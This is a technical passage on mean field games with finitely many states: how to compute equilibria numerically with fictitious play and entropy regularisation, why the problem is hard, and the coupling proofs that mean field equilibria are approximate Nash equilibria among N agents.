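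## Computing an equilibrium numerically

An equilibrium solves the forward equation for μ together with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for V. Each equation depends on the solution of the other, but we know μ at time 0 and V at time T. A standard solver therefore can't step through both equations at once, as it could if we knew μ and V at the same moment. Gomes and Saúde (2017), in *Monotone numerical methods for finite-state mean-field games*, identify these split conditions as the main difficulty in computing a solution.

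One method is to guess V_0, solve both equations forward, and adjust the guess until V_T equals q. In the Left-Right game, this means guessing D_0, whose correct value is 1/12. An error in D_0 grows at least as fast as e^(0.2t), so a guess that is too high by 0.001 misses the target D_50 = 0 by more than 22. Gomes and Saúde instead start from any pair of paths that satisfies the conditions at both ends and gradually deform it into a solution. Their convergence proof requires a monotone game and best jump rates that vary continuously with V, but with finitely many actions these rates change discontinuously.

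### The basic loop

Most methods for games with finitely many actions alternate between the two directions:

1. Solve the forward equation for the mean field μ that the current policy produces.
2. Solve backward against μ for the action values Q.
3. Compute a new policy from Q, and return to step 1.

If the new policy is a best response and equals the old one, it is an equilibrium. But the loop may never converge. As we saw, if everyone in the Left-Right game stays put at first, the next two policies are going right and then going left. The best response to everyone going left is to go right again, so the loop keeps alternating between these two policies, with exploitabilities of 42.0 and 85.5.

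The cause is that the best response switches abruptly. Far from the end of the game, if the fraction on the left is constant at 1/3 + 0.001, D_t is 0.015 and everyone should go right at the full rate. If it is constant at 1/3 − 0.001, everyone should go left, so moving 0.2% of the population reverses the best policy for the rest.

Fictitious play, an older method from game theory, damps these swings by responding to the average of all the mean fields so far. It returns an average of the policies π^i found along the way, weighted by the fraction of agents that each one puts in the state:

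π̄_t(u|x) = Σ_i μ_t^i(x) π_t^i(u|x) / Σ_i μ_t^i(x).

When the rates do not depend on the crowd, this policy produces exactly the averaged mean field. If we start again from "everyone stays" in the Left-Right game, the first five averages have exploitabilities of 3.6, 13.2, 8.2, 0.9 and 4.5. These values rise and fall, but they all stay far below 42.

Perrin, Perolat and colleagues proved in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020) that this kind of averaging works in monotone discrete-time games whose transitions do not depend on the crowd. Their proof replaces the separate iterations with a continuous learning time τ and shows that the exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/τ. For separate iterations, they only conjecture a rate of 1/√j after j iterations, although the exploitability fell at close to 1/j in their experiments with 100 states. The Left-Right game meets their conditions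 once we divide time into short steps. *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) extends the convergence proof to a weaker form of monotonicity.

### Rewarding agents for randomising

Another remedy is to change the game so that the best response varies smoothly. Eich and colleagues add α times the entropy of an agent's action probabilities to its reward per unit of time. The entropy is

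H(π_t(·|x)) = −Σ_u π_t(u|x) ln π_t(u|x).

The entropy of the agent's action distribution is zero when the agent picks one action for certain, and greatest, at ln|U|, when all |U| actions are equally likely. The temperature α sets how strongly the modified game rewards entropy. An equilibrium of the modified game is called a regularised equilibrium.

At each moment the agent now chooses probabilities to maximise Σ_u π(u) Q(u) + αH(π). Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, makes Q(u) − α ln π(u) the same for every action. The solution is the softmax policy,

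π_t(u|x) = exp(Q_t(x, u)/α) / Σ_u' exp(Q_t(x, u')/α).

Putting this back into the objective gives the new backward equation:

−dV_t(x)/dt = α ln Σ_u exp(Q_t(x, u)/α), with V_T(x) = q(x).

Here Q has the same formula as before but uses the new V. The right-hand side, called a log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum that lies between max_u Q_t(x, u) and max_u Q_t(x, u) + α ln|U|. A program should subtract the maximum from every Q before exponentiating and add it back afterwards. Otherwise, at α = 0.001, an action value of −0.8 would give e^(−800), which double precision rounds to zero.

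In the Left-Right game, an agent on the left now tries to change with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.2D_t/α)). With D_t = 1/12, the value at the start of the exact equilibrium, this probability is 54% at α = 0.1 and 84% at α = 0.01. The unregularised best response is to try with probability 100%.

Every crowd now has exactly one best response, which changes continuously with the crowd. Eich and colleagues can therefore use a fixed point theorem for single-valued functions to prove that a regularised equilibrium exists at every α > 0 if the rates and rewards are Lipschitz in the population distribution.

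### What regularising costs

A regularised equilibrium is optimal for agents who value randomness. To see what agents who don't value it could gain, let π be a regularised equilibrium and π̂ any deviation. Since π is optimal in the modified game,

J(π̂, π) + α × (total entropy of π̂) ≤ J(π, π) + α × (total entropy of π),

where total entropy means the expected integral of H along the agent's path. The entropy of π̂ is at least zero and that of π is at most T ln|U|, so

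J(π̂, π) − J(π, π) ≤ αT ln|U|.

This bounds the exploitability of π in the original game. The bound tends to zero with α, so π approximates a Nash equilibrium at low temperatures.

For the Left-Right game at α = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × 50 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5, compared with a total penalty of about 33 in equilibrium. This guarantee is weak because the policy of staying put has an exploitability of 3.6. The actual exploitability is lower than the bound, and we can estimate it by hand.

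The log-sum-exp terms for the two sides differ by exactly r_R − r_L − 0.2D_t, where r_L and r_R are the running rewards on the left and right. D_t therefore satisfies the same equation as in the original game, dD_t/dt = 1 − 3μ_t(L) + 0.2D_t. Let p_t = 1/(1 + e^(0.2D_t/α)), the probability of staying on the left or of changing on the right. The forward equation becomes

dμ_t(L)/dt = 0.2 [p_t − μ_t(L)].

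Far from both ends of the game nothing changes, so D = 5(3m − 1), where m is the fraction on the left, and

m = 1/(1 + e^((3m − 1)/α)).

Agents then choose the worse action with probability m, and lose 0.2D per unit of time while they do. Adding small corrections for the start and end of the game gives the following values.

| α | Fraction on the left in mid-game | Probability of changing in L | Exploitability | Bound αT ln 2 |
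|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.571 | 5.7 | 34.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.647 | 1.05 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.664 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

As α falls, the fraction on the left approaches 1/3, and the probability of changing approaches 2/3 on the left and 1/3 on the right. Many equilibrium policies keep the fraction on the left at 1/3, and the regularised policy approaches the one with the highest average entropy.

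### Fixed-point iteration and regularised fictitious play

Eich and colleagues adapt two algorithms to the regularised game. Fixed-point iteration is the basic loop with a softmax:

1. Start from some policy, such as one that gives every action equal probability.
2. Solve the forward equation for its mean field.
3. Solve the log-sum-exp equation backward for Q.
4. Replace the policy by the softmax of Q, and return to step 2.

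Their version of fictitious play keeps a running average μ̄ of the mean fields:

1. Start from some policy and let μ̄ be its mean field.
2. Solve the log-sum-exp equation backward against μ̄.
3. Take the softmax policy and compute the mean field μ that it produces.
4. Replace μ̄ by (1 − w)μ + wμ̄, where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

If μ̄ stops changing, it equals the mean field of the latest policy, and that policy is a regularised equilibrium. Averaging the policies at the end is therefore only needed without regularisation, where the latest best response may be to always go left or always go right.

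A calculation for the Left-Right game shows what the averaging does. Suppose the crowd's fraction on the left is wrong by a small constant d in the middle of the game. Then D is wrong by 15d, and the softmax response produces a crowd whose error is −3m(1 − m)d/α. At α = 1 this is −0.73d, so the error shrinks with each step of fixed-point iteration. At α = 0.1 it is −6.9d, so the error grows and changes sign at every step. The boundary between shrinking and growing errors is at α ≈ 0.7.

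With fictitious play, the error at α = 0.1 is multiplied by w − 6.9(1 − w) instead, so it shrinks if w is above about 0.75. At α = 0.01, w has to exceed 0.97. Convergence is then slow, because errors that vary quickly over time are multiplied by about w in each iteration. With w = 0.98, each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 114 iterations.

### The experiments

Eich and colleagues ran both algorithms on the Left-Right game at temperatures α = 1 and α = 0.1. At each iteration they measured the exploitability in the original game and the equivalent quantity in the regularised game, which is zero at a regularised equilibrium. Both algorithms converged at α = 1. At α = 0.1 fixed-point iteration oscillated, but fictitious play still converged, and the resulting policy had lower exploitability than at α = 1. These results agree with the calculation above.

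They then tried fictitious play on a randomly generated game with ten states, two actions and a horizon of 10. They drew the 180 transition rates and 20 basic rewards from a uniform distribution, and added −ln μ(x) to the reward in state x to make agents avoid crowds. Fictitious play converged at α = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.002, with exploitability falling as α fell, but it did not converge at 0.001. The guarantee αT ln 2 is already 0.014 at α = 0.002, so the failure at 0.001 loses little accuracy here. The averaging weight, which the paper does not report, may have been too low for that temperature.

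Both of these games are favourable cases because their transition rates do not depend on the crowd and crowding lowers rewards in a way that satisfies the monotonicity condition. The epidemic game has neither property. Eich and colleagues used fictitious play on it at temperatures from 0.1 to 10 and found that the average fraction infected over the game rose with the temperature.

The mechanism is easy to see near the end of the game, when, as we saw, quarantine is better for susceptible agents once about 1.1% of the crowd is infected. If 5% is infected, its net gain is 5 × 0.05 × 35 − 2 = 6.75 per unit of time. At α = 1 about one susceptible agent in a thousand stays out of quarantine. At α = 10 about a third do. (The paper's appendix lists a loss of 12 for a susceptible agent in quarantine, which appears to be a misprint for 2.)

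As the temperature α grows without limit, the probability that an agent chooses quarantine approaches 1/2. In the limit, the infected fraction follows dy/dt = 2.5y(1 − y) − 0.2y and rises from 1% to about half by time 2, and eventually to 92%. A modeller who raises α only to make the algorithm converge would therefore predict a much worse epidemic than rational agents would produce.

### When convergence is guaranteed

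Eich and colleagues prove that fixed-point iteration converges to a unique regularised equilibrium when α is large enough. One pass through the loop multiplies the distance between two policies by at most L_α, which tends to zero as α grows. When L_α is below 1, the loop is a contraction, so Banach's fixed point theorem gives convergence from every starting policy.

The theorem does not help in choosing the temperature α because the bound on L_α grows exponentially with the horizon. For the Left-Right game with T = 50, the bound falls below 1 only when α exceeds 10^16, whereas α = 1 was enough in the experiment.

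Yan and colleagues remove the dependence on the horizon by discounting future rewards at a rate β. Let B be twice the highest rate at which an agent can leave a state. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward, which limits how much the reward can change relative to the sum of the absolute changes in the population fractions. If the transition rates do not depend on the crowd, their condition is that

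κ = (L_r/α) × B/(η − B) × [1 + B/(β − B − η)] < 1

for some η between B and β − B. The number η comes from the way the proof measures the distance between two policies, with a weight of e^(−ηt) on their difference at time t. It has to exceed the rate at which errors can grow in the forward equation. But it must not be so large that it outweighs the discounting, which damps errors in the backward equation. For such an η to exist, β must be greater than 2B.

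For the Left-Right game, B = 0.4 and L_r = 1. With a discount rate of 2, η = 1.2 gives κ = 0.5 × 2/α = 1/α. No other η gives a smaller κ, so the condition guarantees convergence for every horizon if α is above 1. Yan and colleagues also derive a sharper condition for each fixed horizon. For T = 5, it requires α to be above 0.62.

This is much more usable than 10^16, but it applies to a different game. With β = 2, a reward one unit of time ahead counts for only 14% of its value, and changing sides takes 5 units on average, so agents have little reason to move. At α = 1 they try to change with a probability of 51% on the left and 49% on the right, which is close to tossing a coin. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since the actual boundary is near α = 0.07 according to the error calculation we used for the undiscounted game.

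The epidemic model cannot realistically meet this requirement. Agents can become infected at rates up to 5, and these rates depend on the crowd, which raises the lower limit on η. The discount rate would have to exceed 25, so agents would look barely 0.04 units of time ahead, although an infection lasts 5 units on average.

The same paper bounds the effect of truncating an infinite horizon. If κ < 1, the equilibrium policies at time t for horizon T and for an infinite horizon differ by at most a constant times e^(−η(T − t)). In the Left-Right game with β = 2 and α = 2, the constant is 0.68, so the probability of changing differs by less than 0.001 five time units before the end. To compute the first part of an infinite-horizon equilibrium, one can therefore solve a finite game somewhat longer than that part and discard the end.

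Yan and colleagues also bound the distance between the discounted and undiscounted equilibria over the same finite horizon, but the bound grows with βT². For the Left-Right game with β = α = 2 and T = 50, it is about 3,400, while the distance can never exceed 2. Discounting strongly enough to guarantee convergence is therefore not a reliable way to find the original equilibrium in this game.

None of these theorems covers the version of fictitious play that worked best in the experiments, and Eich and colleagues leave a proof of its convergence to future work. The closest result is for games in which agents decide when to stop. *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves that, under the Lasry-Lions monotonicity condition, a version of fictitious play for these games converges from any starting point to the unique regularised equilibrium.

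### Why no method is fast on every game

The mean field makes a game with many players smaller, but finding an equilibrium can still be hard in the worst case. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in discrete-time mean field games with Lipschitz rewards and transitions, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game with finitely many players. This holds even with two time steps and transitions that do not depend on the crowd. An approximate equilibrium here is one whose exploitability is at most a fixed constant divided by the number of states.

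A related construction in the same paper, with rewards linear in the population fractions, shows the source of the difficulty. It starts from any two-player game. Half the population starts in a state representing player 1 and half in a state representing player 2. In the first step, each agent moves to a state representing one of its player's strategies. In the second, it receives the expected payoff of that strategy against the mix of strategies in the other half. An equilibrium of the mean field game then gives an equilibrium of the two-player game, so a fast method for finding the first would also find the second quickly.

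Therefore, no algorithm solves every such game in polynomial time unless P = PPAD. Regularisation cannot avoid this, because a regularised equilibrium at a low enough temperature is an approximate Nash equilibrium. A method that found such equilibria quickly in every game would also solve the hard problem.

Computing stationary equilibria can be hard even before agents optimise. Yardim and colleagues show that when transitions depend on the population distribution, finding a distribution that stays approximately constant under a given policy is PPAD-complete.

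As with the earlier hardness results, a particular game may still be easy. The constructions use a growing number of states, while the botnet game has only four. As far as anyone knows, monotone games and games where the loop is a contraction are outside the hard class. With linear rewards, the proof treats the desired accuracy as part of the input, so it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. The theorems also cover only discrete time and do not settle the continuous-time case, though there is no obvious reason why it should be easier.

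### Checking a computed equilibrium

Since convergence is rarely guaranteed in advance, it makes sense to run the algorithm and test what comes out.

A first check is to halve the step size, solve again and compare the mean fields and values. In N-player games where agents choose their own jump rates, Höfer and colleagues show that discrete-time equilibria approach the continuous-time one as the step shrinks. The fastest rate limits the step length. In the epidemic game this rate is 5, so a simple forward step longer than 0.2 could move more agents out of a state than it contains. A low temperature also calls for shorter steps, because the policy changes faster near the times when the best action switches. A high-order method such as Runge-Kutta loses much of its advantage if the policy jumps.

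The next step is to compute the exploitability in the original game with the shortfall formula. This requires the mean field of the returned policy, since the running average may still differ from it. It also requires the ordinary backward equation, which has a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. In the Left-Right game at α = 0.1, a fully converged run has exploitability zero in the regularised game and 1.05 in the original game. If both exploitabilities are well above zero, the algorithm has not converged, and more iterations or a higher averaging weight may help. If only the exploitability in the original game is too large, the temperature is too high.

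Perrin and colleagues suggest comparing the exploitability with that of the policy the algorithm starts from. In the Left-Right game, choosing both actions with equal probability has an exploitability of 10.9. An exploitability of 1.05 is 90% lower and equals about 3% of the total penalty. If the intended use requires a lower value, a practical approach is to lower α in stages, starting each run from the previous answer.

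Finally, it is worth repeating the calculation from several starting policies, because low exploitability does not rule out other equilibria. In the game where agents like company and half of them start on each side, an algorithm that starts from equal probabilities keeps the population evenly split. Neither side then has an advantage, so the softmax returns equal probabilities again and the algorithm stops at once with an exploitability of zero. The result is an equilibrium with an expected reward of 25, but the algorithm has missed the equilibria in which everyone goes to the same side and the expected reward is 46.3.

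A run that starts from "everyone goes left" can find one of those, but only at a low temperature. With a constant crowd, the regularised version of this game has three equilibria when α is below 0.5 and only the even split when α is above 0.5. A search for other equilibria should therefore include runs at the lowest temperature at which the algorithm still converges.

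## Why the equilibrium nearly holds among N agents

These methods compute a policy for an infinite population, but a finite number of agents, say 1,000 computer owners, will use it. The owners' empirical distribution fluctuates around the mean field, and each owner slightly influences the others. When N is large, no owner can gain much from either effect by deviating from the policy.

To state this precisely, let J^N(π̂, π) be the expected reward of one agent who follows π̂ while the other N − 1 follow π. It differs from J(π̂, π) only in that the rates and rewards depend on the random μ_t^N instead of on μ_t. Suppose the rates are Lipschitz in the population distribution and the rewards are continuous in it. If π is a mean field Nash equilibrium, then

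J^N(π̂, π) ≤ J^N(π, π) + ε_N for every deviation π̂,

where ε_N does not depend on π̂ and tends to 0 as N grows. If the rewards are Lipschitz too, ε_N is at most a constant divided by √N.

The policy π is local, so the agents can follow it without observing anyone else. Cecchin and Fischer, however, let the deviator base its actions on the history of all N agents so far.

The theorem applies to each mean field equilibrium separately. In the game where agents like company, "everyone goes left", "everyone stays" and "everyone turns at time 23.3" are all ε-Nash equilibria among N agents, with ε tending to 0 as N grows. The theorem does not imply that every equilibrium of the N-agent game is close to a mean field equilibrium, and with informed policies some are not.

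The proof compares the N-agent game with the limit in four steps. Cecchin and Fischer use distances between states for these steps, but with finitely many states it is simpler to count the agents whose states differ.

### One deviator barely moves the crowd

If one agent is in a different state, two of the population fractions change by 1/N each, a total change of 2/N. The deviator also affects other agents, who affect others in turn. In the small botnet model, where a third of the computers are infected, a computer that is always infected infects others at a total rate of about 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.1, and disturbances to the infected fraction die out at rate 0.2. On average, it therefore keeps 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 more of the other computers infected than a computer that is always clean. This number does not depend on N, so the effect on the infected fraction is of order 1/N.

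For a general bound, we run the N-agent game twice with the same random events, once with the deviation and once without. Cecchin and Fischer define these shared events using a construction from earlier work by Graham. For each state an agent might jump to, they scatter marks at random over a plane of time and height, with an average of one mark per unit of area. The agent jumps to that state whenever a mark appears below its current transition rate to that state. Marks below height 0.2, for example, appear at rate 0.2, so the jumps have the right probabilities.

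Suppose a susceptible agent in the epidemic game faces a population that is 20% infected in one run and 21% infected in the other. Its infection rates are then 1 and 1.05. A mark below 1 infects the agent in both runs, and a mark between 1 and 1.05 infects it only in the second. The two versions of the agent therefore separate at rate 0.05, the difference between the two infection rates.

Let L_Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the rates. If the population fractions change by a total of d, the rates at which an agent jumps to other states change by at most L_Λ d in total. Let a_t be the expected number of other agents who have separated by time t, divided by N. Agents who separate and later happen to meet again still count. The expected total difference between the two empirical distributions is at most 2/N + 2a_t, and agents who are still together separate at a rate of at most L_Λ times the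 difference. Hence

da_t/dt ≤ L_Λ (2/N + 2a_t), with a_0 = 0.

By Grönwall's inequality, a_t is at most (e^(2L_Λ t) − 1)/N, the solution of the equation obtained by replacing ≤ with =. So one deviator changes the empirical distribution by at most 2e^(2L_Λ t)/N in expectation, whatever it does.

### Coupling the agents to independent copies

The next step is to show that the empirical distribution stays close to μ_t when everyone follows π. The formula for the standard deviation of a fraction would be enough if the agents were independent, but in general they are not.

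The remedy is to give every agent an imaginary copy. The copy has the same starting state, policy and marks as the agent, but its rates depend on the deterministic μ_t instead of μ_t^N. The copies don't affect one another and their marks are independent, so the copies are independent. Each is in state x at time t with probability μ_t(x), because μ_t satisfies the forward equation.

The fraction of copies in state x therefore has mean μ_t(x), and its expected absolute error is at most its standard deviation. Adding over the states and using the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, we get an expected total error of at most

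Σ_x √(μ_t(x)(1 − μ_t(x))/N) ≤ √((|X| − 1)/N),

where |X| is the number of states. With four states and 10,000 agents, this is 0.017. Cecchin and Fischer note that the order 1/√N cannot be improved for this error.

It remains to compare the real agents with their copies. Let b_t be the expected fraction of agents who have separated from their copies by time t. The expected total distance between μ_t^N and μ_t is at most √((|X| − 1)/N) + 2b_t, and the agents still with their copies separate at a rate of at most L_Λ times the distance. Grönwall's inequality now gives

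E Σ_x |μ_t^N(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ e^(2L_Λ t) √((|X| − 1)/N).

This is a coupling argument, and its result is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. The agents start out independent, and although they interact, any fixed number of them stay in the same states as their independent copies with probability tending to 1 as N grows.

In the Left-Right game the rates do not depend on the crowd, so L_Λ = 0 and the agents never separate from their copies. In the epidemic game L_Λ = 2.5 and the factor reaches e^50 by time 10, so the proof establishes convergence but its bound is too large to be useful. The factor allows for the worst case, in which every disturbance keeps growing, but in the botnet example disturbances die out.

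Combining the two steps, we find that with a deviator present the expected total distance between the empirical distribution and μ_t is at most e^(2L_Λ t) η_N, where

η_N = √((|X| − 1)/N) + 2/N.

The argument doesn't require π to vary smoothly in time, because an agent and its copy in the same state use the same action probabilities even if π switches abruptly. An informed policy would need more care, because the agent would respond to μ_t^N and its copy to μ_t.

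### From fractions to rewards

The deviator also has a copy that faces μ_t and takes the same actions at the same times. The two separate at an expected rate of at most L_Λ e^(2L_Λ t) η_N, so the probability that they have separated by time T is at most η_N (e^(2L_Λ T) − 1)/2.

While they are together, their reward rates differ by at most L_r times the distance between the empirical distribution and μ_t. After they separate, the difference can be as large as R, the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward rates. Let S be the same gap for the terminal reward. Adding everything up gives

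|J^N(π̂, π) − J(π̂, π)| ≤ η_N (e^(2L_Λ T) − 1) [L_r/(2L_Λ) + (RT + S)/2].

If L_Λ = 0, the right-hand side becomes η_N L_r T.

The bound does not depend on π̂. We need this because the most profitable deviation can change with N. If we only knew that the error tends to 0 for each fixed π̂, an agent might still gain a substantial amount from the best deviation at each N.

If the deviator watches the other agents, J(π̂, π) in this inequality stands for the expected reward of its copy. The copy's actions then depend on the other agents' jumps, but its expected reward is still at most J(π, π), because the crowd it faces is deterministic and the marks that determine its own future jumps are independent of the past.

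### Putting the inequalities together

Let ε_N be twice the bound on the difference in rewards. Then

J^N(π̂, π) ≤ J(π̂, π) + ε_N/2 ≤ J(π, π) + ε_N/2 ≤ J^N(π, π) + ε_N.

The first inequality compares the deviator in the N-agent game with the deviator in the limit. The second holds because π is a mean field equilibrium, and the third compares an agent who follows π in the limit with the same agent in the N-agent game. Doncel and colleagues prove their version of the theorem with the same chain of inequalities.

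In the Left-Right game, L_r = 1 and T = 50, so ε_N = 100/√N + 200/N, which is about 1 for 10,000 agents. This is the general proof's upper bound on what an agent could gain by deviating, and the actual gain may be smaller.

The chain of inequalities also works for a policy that is only approximately an equilibrium. If π has exploitability δ in the limit, the second inequality has an extra δ, and no agent can gain more than δ + ε_N by deviating. For example, the regularised policy for the Left-Right game at α = 0.1 has an exploitability of 1.05, so its guarantee is 1.05 + ε_N however accurately the regularised game is solved. Beyond a certain N, lowering the temperature therefore improves the guarantee more than adding agents does.

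Conversely, if a deviation gains δ in the limit, it gains at least δ − ε_N among N agents, so a policy with a profitable deviation in the limit also has one when N is large enough. In the Left-Right game, when everyone else stays put, one agent can gain 3.6 by going right in the limit, and close to 3.6 with enough agents.

### The published theorems

Several papers prove such a theorem for different games. *An Epsilon-Nash Equilibrium for Non-Linear Markov Games* (Basna, Hilbert and Kolokoltsov, 2014) states the strongest bound, of order 1/N, under the most restrictive conditions on the rewards. The next table compares its theorem with three others.

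| Theorem | Main assumptions | What the deviator may use | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doncel and colleagues | Finitely many actions, Lipschitz rates, continuous rewards | Own state and time | Tends to 0 |
| Cecchin and Fischer | Compact set of actions, Lipschitz rates and rewards | Everything that has happened so far | Constant/√N |
| Basna and colleagues | Rates linear in the control, rewards quadratic and concave in it, both smooth in the population | Own state and time | Constant/N |
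| Carmona and Wang | Rates independent of the crowd, Lipschitz rewards | The histories of all agents | Tends to 0 |

The theorem of Doncel and colleagues, stated for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon, fits the games treated here most directly. The infinite horizon causes no difficulty if we only want ε_N to tend to 0, because we can first drop rewards so late that discounting makes them negligible and then let N grow. For the main step, the uniform convergence of J^N to J, Doncel and colleagues cite another paper's theorem about policies that do not depend on time.

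Allowing only local deviations could be a serious limitation, since real agents may well watch each other. In the Left-Right game, for instance, an agent who can see the actual fractions can move to whichever side is less crowded than it should be. The coupling proof shows that such an agent still gains at most ε_N. The others follow a local policy and do not react to the fractions, so the agent can exploit only small chance fluctuations.

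For a game with finitely many actions, the theorem of Cecchin and Fischer is therefore the most useful of the four. It covers rates that depend on the crowd, allows the widest class of deviations and gives a rate of convergence. Their version for policies that depend on the current state also requires rates and rewards to be Lipschitz in the action. This holds automatically with finitely many actions, because different actions are at least some fixed distance apart.

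Basna and colleagues obtain a rate of 1/N because errors in opposite directions largely cancel in the expected value of a smooth function of the population. Their agents choose from a convex set of controls, and the quadratic reward makes the best control unique and Lipschitz in the data. These assumptions exclude the finite-action games with ties. The initial empirical distribution must also be within C/N of μ_0 for some constant C. Independent draws miss by about 1/√N, which is too much. In the Left-Right game with 1,000 agents, the number starting on the left would have to be within a few agents of 400.

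The last step of the paper's printed proof also has a problem. It bounds the absolute difference between the equilibrium reward and the deviator's reward by a constant divided by N. This cannot hold for every deviation, because an agent can always deviate in a way that greatly lowers its reward. An ε-Nash equilibrium only requires an upper bound on the deviator's gain. Comparing the deviator's reward in the N-agent game with its reward in the limit, as in the chain above, would be enough to get that bound, and the paper has an estimate of this type before the final theorem.

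Carmona and Wang use a change of probability instead of coupling. When the rates do not depend on the crowd and everyone follows the equilibrium policy, the agents are independent, and the mean squared distance between μ_t^N and μ_t is at most |X|/(4N). If one agent deviates, the probability of each of its paths is multiplied by a weight. Carmona and Wang show that the mean square of this weight is bounded by a constant that does not depend on N or the deviation. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected distance under the new probabilities is then at most a constant times the root-mean-square distance under the old ones.

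If the rewards depend only on the distribution of states, this argument gives a bound of order 1/√N. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also allows rewards to depend on the distribution of actions, and when actions are points in a space of more than two dimensions, that distribution can converge much more slowly as N grows.

The weights work only if any jump possible under one action is also possible under the others. The Left-Right game violates this condition because agents who stay cannot cross. If a deviator crosses where the equilibrium policy is to stay, the resulting path has probability zero under that policy, and no weight can make that probability positive. The variant in which agents who choose to stay cross anyway at rate 0.01 satisfies the condition. The theorem does not cover the epidemic and botnet games, whether or not they meet it, because their jump rates depend on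 the crowd.

Papers often cite Gomes and colleagues for the approximation theorem. According to Cecchin and Fischer, Gomes and colleagues obtain a bound of order 1/√N for a model in which each agent directly chooses its transition rate. The theorem also assumes a uniformly convex cost, so it does not apply to games with finitely many actions, such as one where an owner can only switch a defence system on or off. Those games need one of the other proofs.

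### Replacing a randomised policy by an ordinary one

The equilibrium policy may require agents to randomise. Cecchin and Fischer use randomised policies only in the limit, and their N agents take a single action at each moment. For the N agents, they replace randomising with quick switching between actions, which has almost the same effect by the chattering lemma.

The construction divides time into short intervals. Within each interval, an agent in state x takes each available action in turn, for a share of the interval equal to that action's average probability under the randomised policy during the previous interval. In the first interval, the agent takes an arbitrary action because there is no previous interval. As the intervals become shorter, the distribution of the agent's path and its expected reward approach those of the randomised policy.

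For example, in the Left-Right variant where agents who choose stay still cross at rate 0.01, agents on the left had to choose change with probability 5.3% to keep 1/3 of the population there. With intervals of length 1, they can instead choose change for 0.053 units of time and stay for the remaining 0.947. Since they all do so at the same moments, the fraction on the left falls by about 0.003 and rises back in each interval. With intervals of length 0.1, it moves by only 0.0003.

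Cecchin and Fischer choose the intervals so short that the replacement adds an error of at most 1/√N, the same order as the error from having finitely many agents. The N agents thus have an approximate equilibrium in which no agent needs to randomize. They note that this step needs the finite state space, because with finitely many states one can make the intervals short enough for every state at once. They do not know whether the lemma extends to policies on an uncountable set of states.

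If the agents can randomise, the lemma is unnecessary. We can treat the vector of action probabilities as the action. These vectors form a compact set, and the rates and rewards are linear in them, so the coupling proof applies directly. The lemma is useful for equipment that can follow a timetable but has no source of random numbers, or when constantly redrawing an action would be impractical.

### Where continuity matters

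The proof uses the Lipschitz condition on the rewards only to get a rate. If the rewards are only continuous in the population distribution, they still differ little when μ_t^N is close to μ_t, and large distances between the two are unlikely. Cecchin and Fischer remark that ε_N then still tends to 0, but possibly more slowly than 1/√N. For example, suppose a reward contains the term −√|μ(L) − 1/3| and the fraction of agents on the left is 1/3 in the limit. With N agents, this fraction fluctuates by about 1/√N, so the term is typically of order N^(−1/4) and shrinks by a factor of only about 3 when N grows a hundredfold.

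If a reward jumps exactly where the mean field settles, the theorem can fail altogether. In the earlier game, everyone starts in state 1, action b moves agents to state 2 at rate 1, and action a has reward 0 and keeps agents where they are. Let b have reward 1 per unit of time while less than half the population is in state 2, 0 when exactly half is, and −0.5 when more than half is. The limit game has an equilibrium in which everyone takes b until half are in state 2, at time 0.69, and then takes a.

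Among N agents, the fraction in state 2 at time 0.69 is random. It ends up slightly above one half in about half of all cases and slightly below in about half, and then stays there. An agent can keep taking b after that time without observing the others, and expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per unit of time, while everyone else gets 0. Over a horizon of 10 the gain is about 2.3, and it does not shrink as N grows. The mean field equilibrium depends on the reward when the fraction is exactly one half, which almost never happens in a large finite population.

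Replacing the jump with a steep slope makes the theorem apply again, but only for very large populations. If the reward changes linearly between 50% and 51%, the fluctuations have to be small compared with one percentage point, and with 10,000 agents their standard deviation is still half a percentage point.

The Lipschitz condition on the rates is just as important. In the artificial epidemic, the infection rate is √y, where y is the infected share, and nobody is infected at the start. One solution of the forward equation stays at zero and another rises. The N-agent game always follows the first, because the infection rate is zero when no agents are infected. Suppose agents can buy insurance that costs 0.1 per unit of time and pays y. Buying from time 0.66 on is optimal on the second path, so that strategy and path form an equilibrium in the limit. But if N agents follow the strategy, their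 insurance never pays out. Each could gain about 0.93 over a horizon of 10 by not buying, whatever N is.

### A bound for every starting state

J^N averages over the agent's starting state, so even when ε_N is small, a few agents who start in unusual states could in principle gain a lot by deviating. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, observe that nearly all earlier approximation theorems bound only the average gain. They instead consider each agent's gain given its own starting state, and seek a bound that holds for all agents at once.

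They prove such a bound for one-period games and for agents who diffuse through continuous states. It holds for every starting state if the dynamics satisfy a strong Lipschitz condition, in which the distance between two populations is measured with each individual displacement capped at 1. The more usual condition has no cap, and one agent at an extreme position can noticeably change the population average even when N is large. For this case they introduce the (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent who starts within distance N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε. The definition doesn't limit the gains of agents who start further away, but the radius grows with N, so it eventually covers any given starting state.

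Djete and Touzi say that their uniform bound is not new when the state space is compact, which includes every game with finitely many states. The ordinary theorem bounds an agent's average gain from deviating by ε_N. Suppose an agent plans to deviate only if it starts in state x, which happens with probability μ_0(x). Its average gain is μ_0(x) times its gain from x, so the gain from x is at most ε_N/μ_0(x). In the epidemic game, where 1% start infected, the bound for those agents is a hundred times larger than the average one, but it tends to 0 at the same rate. With infinitely many possible starting states, there may be no smallest probability to divide by, and in that case the ordinary theorem alone does not give a single bound for all agents.

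## How large the error is for a given number of agents

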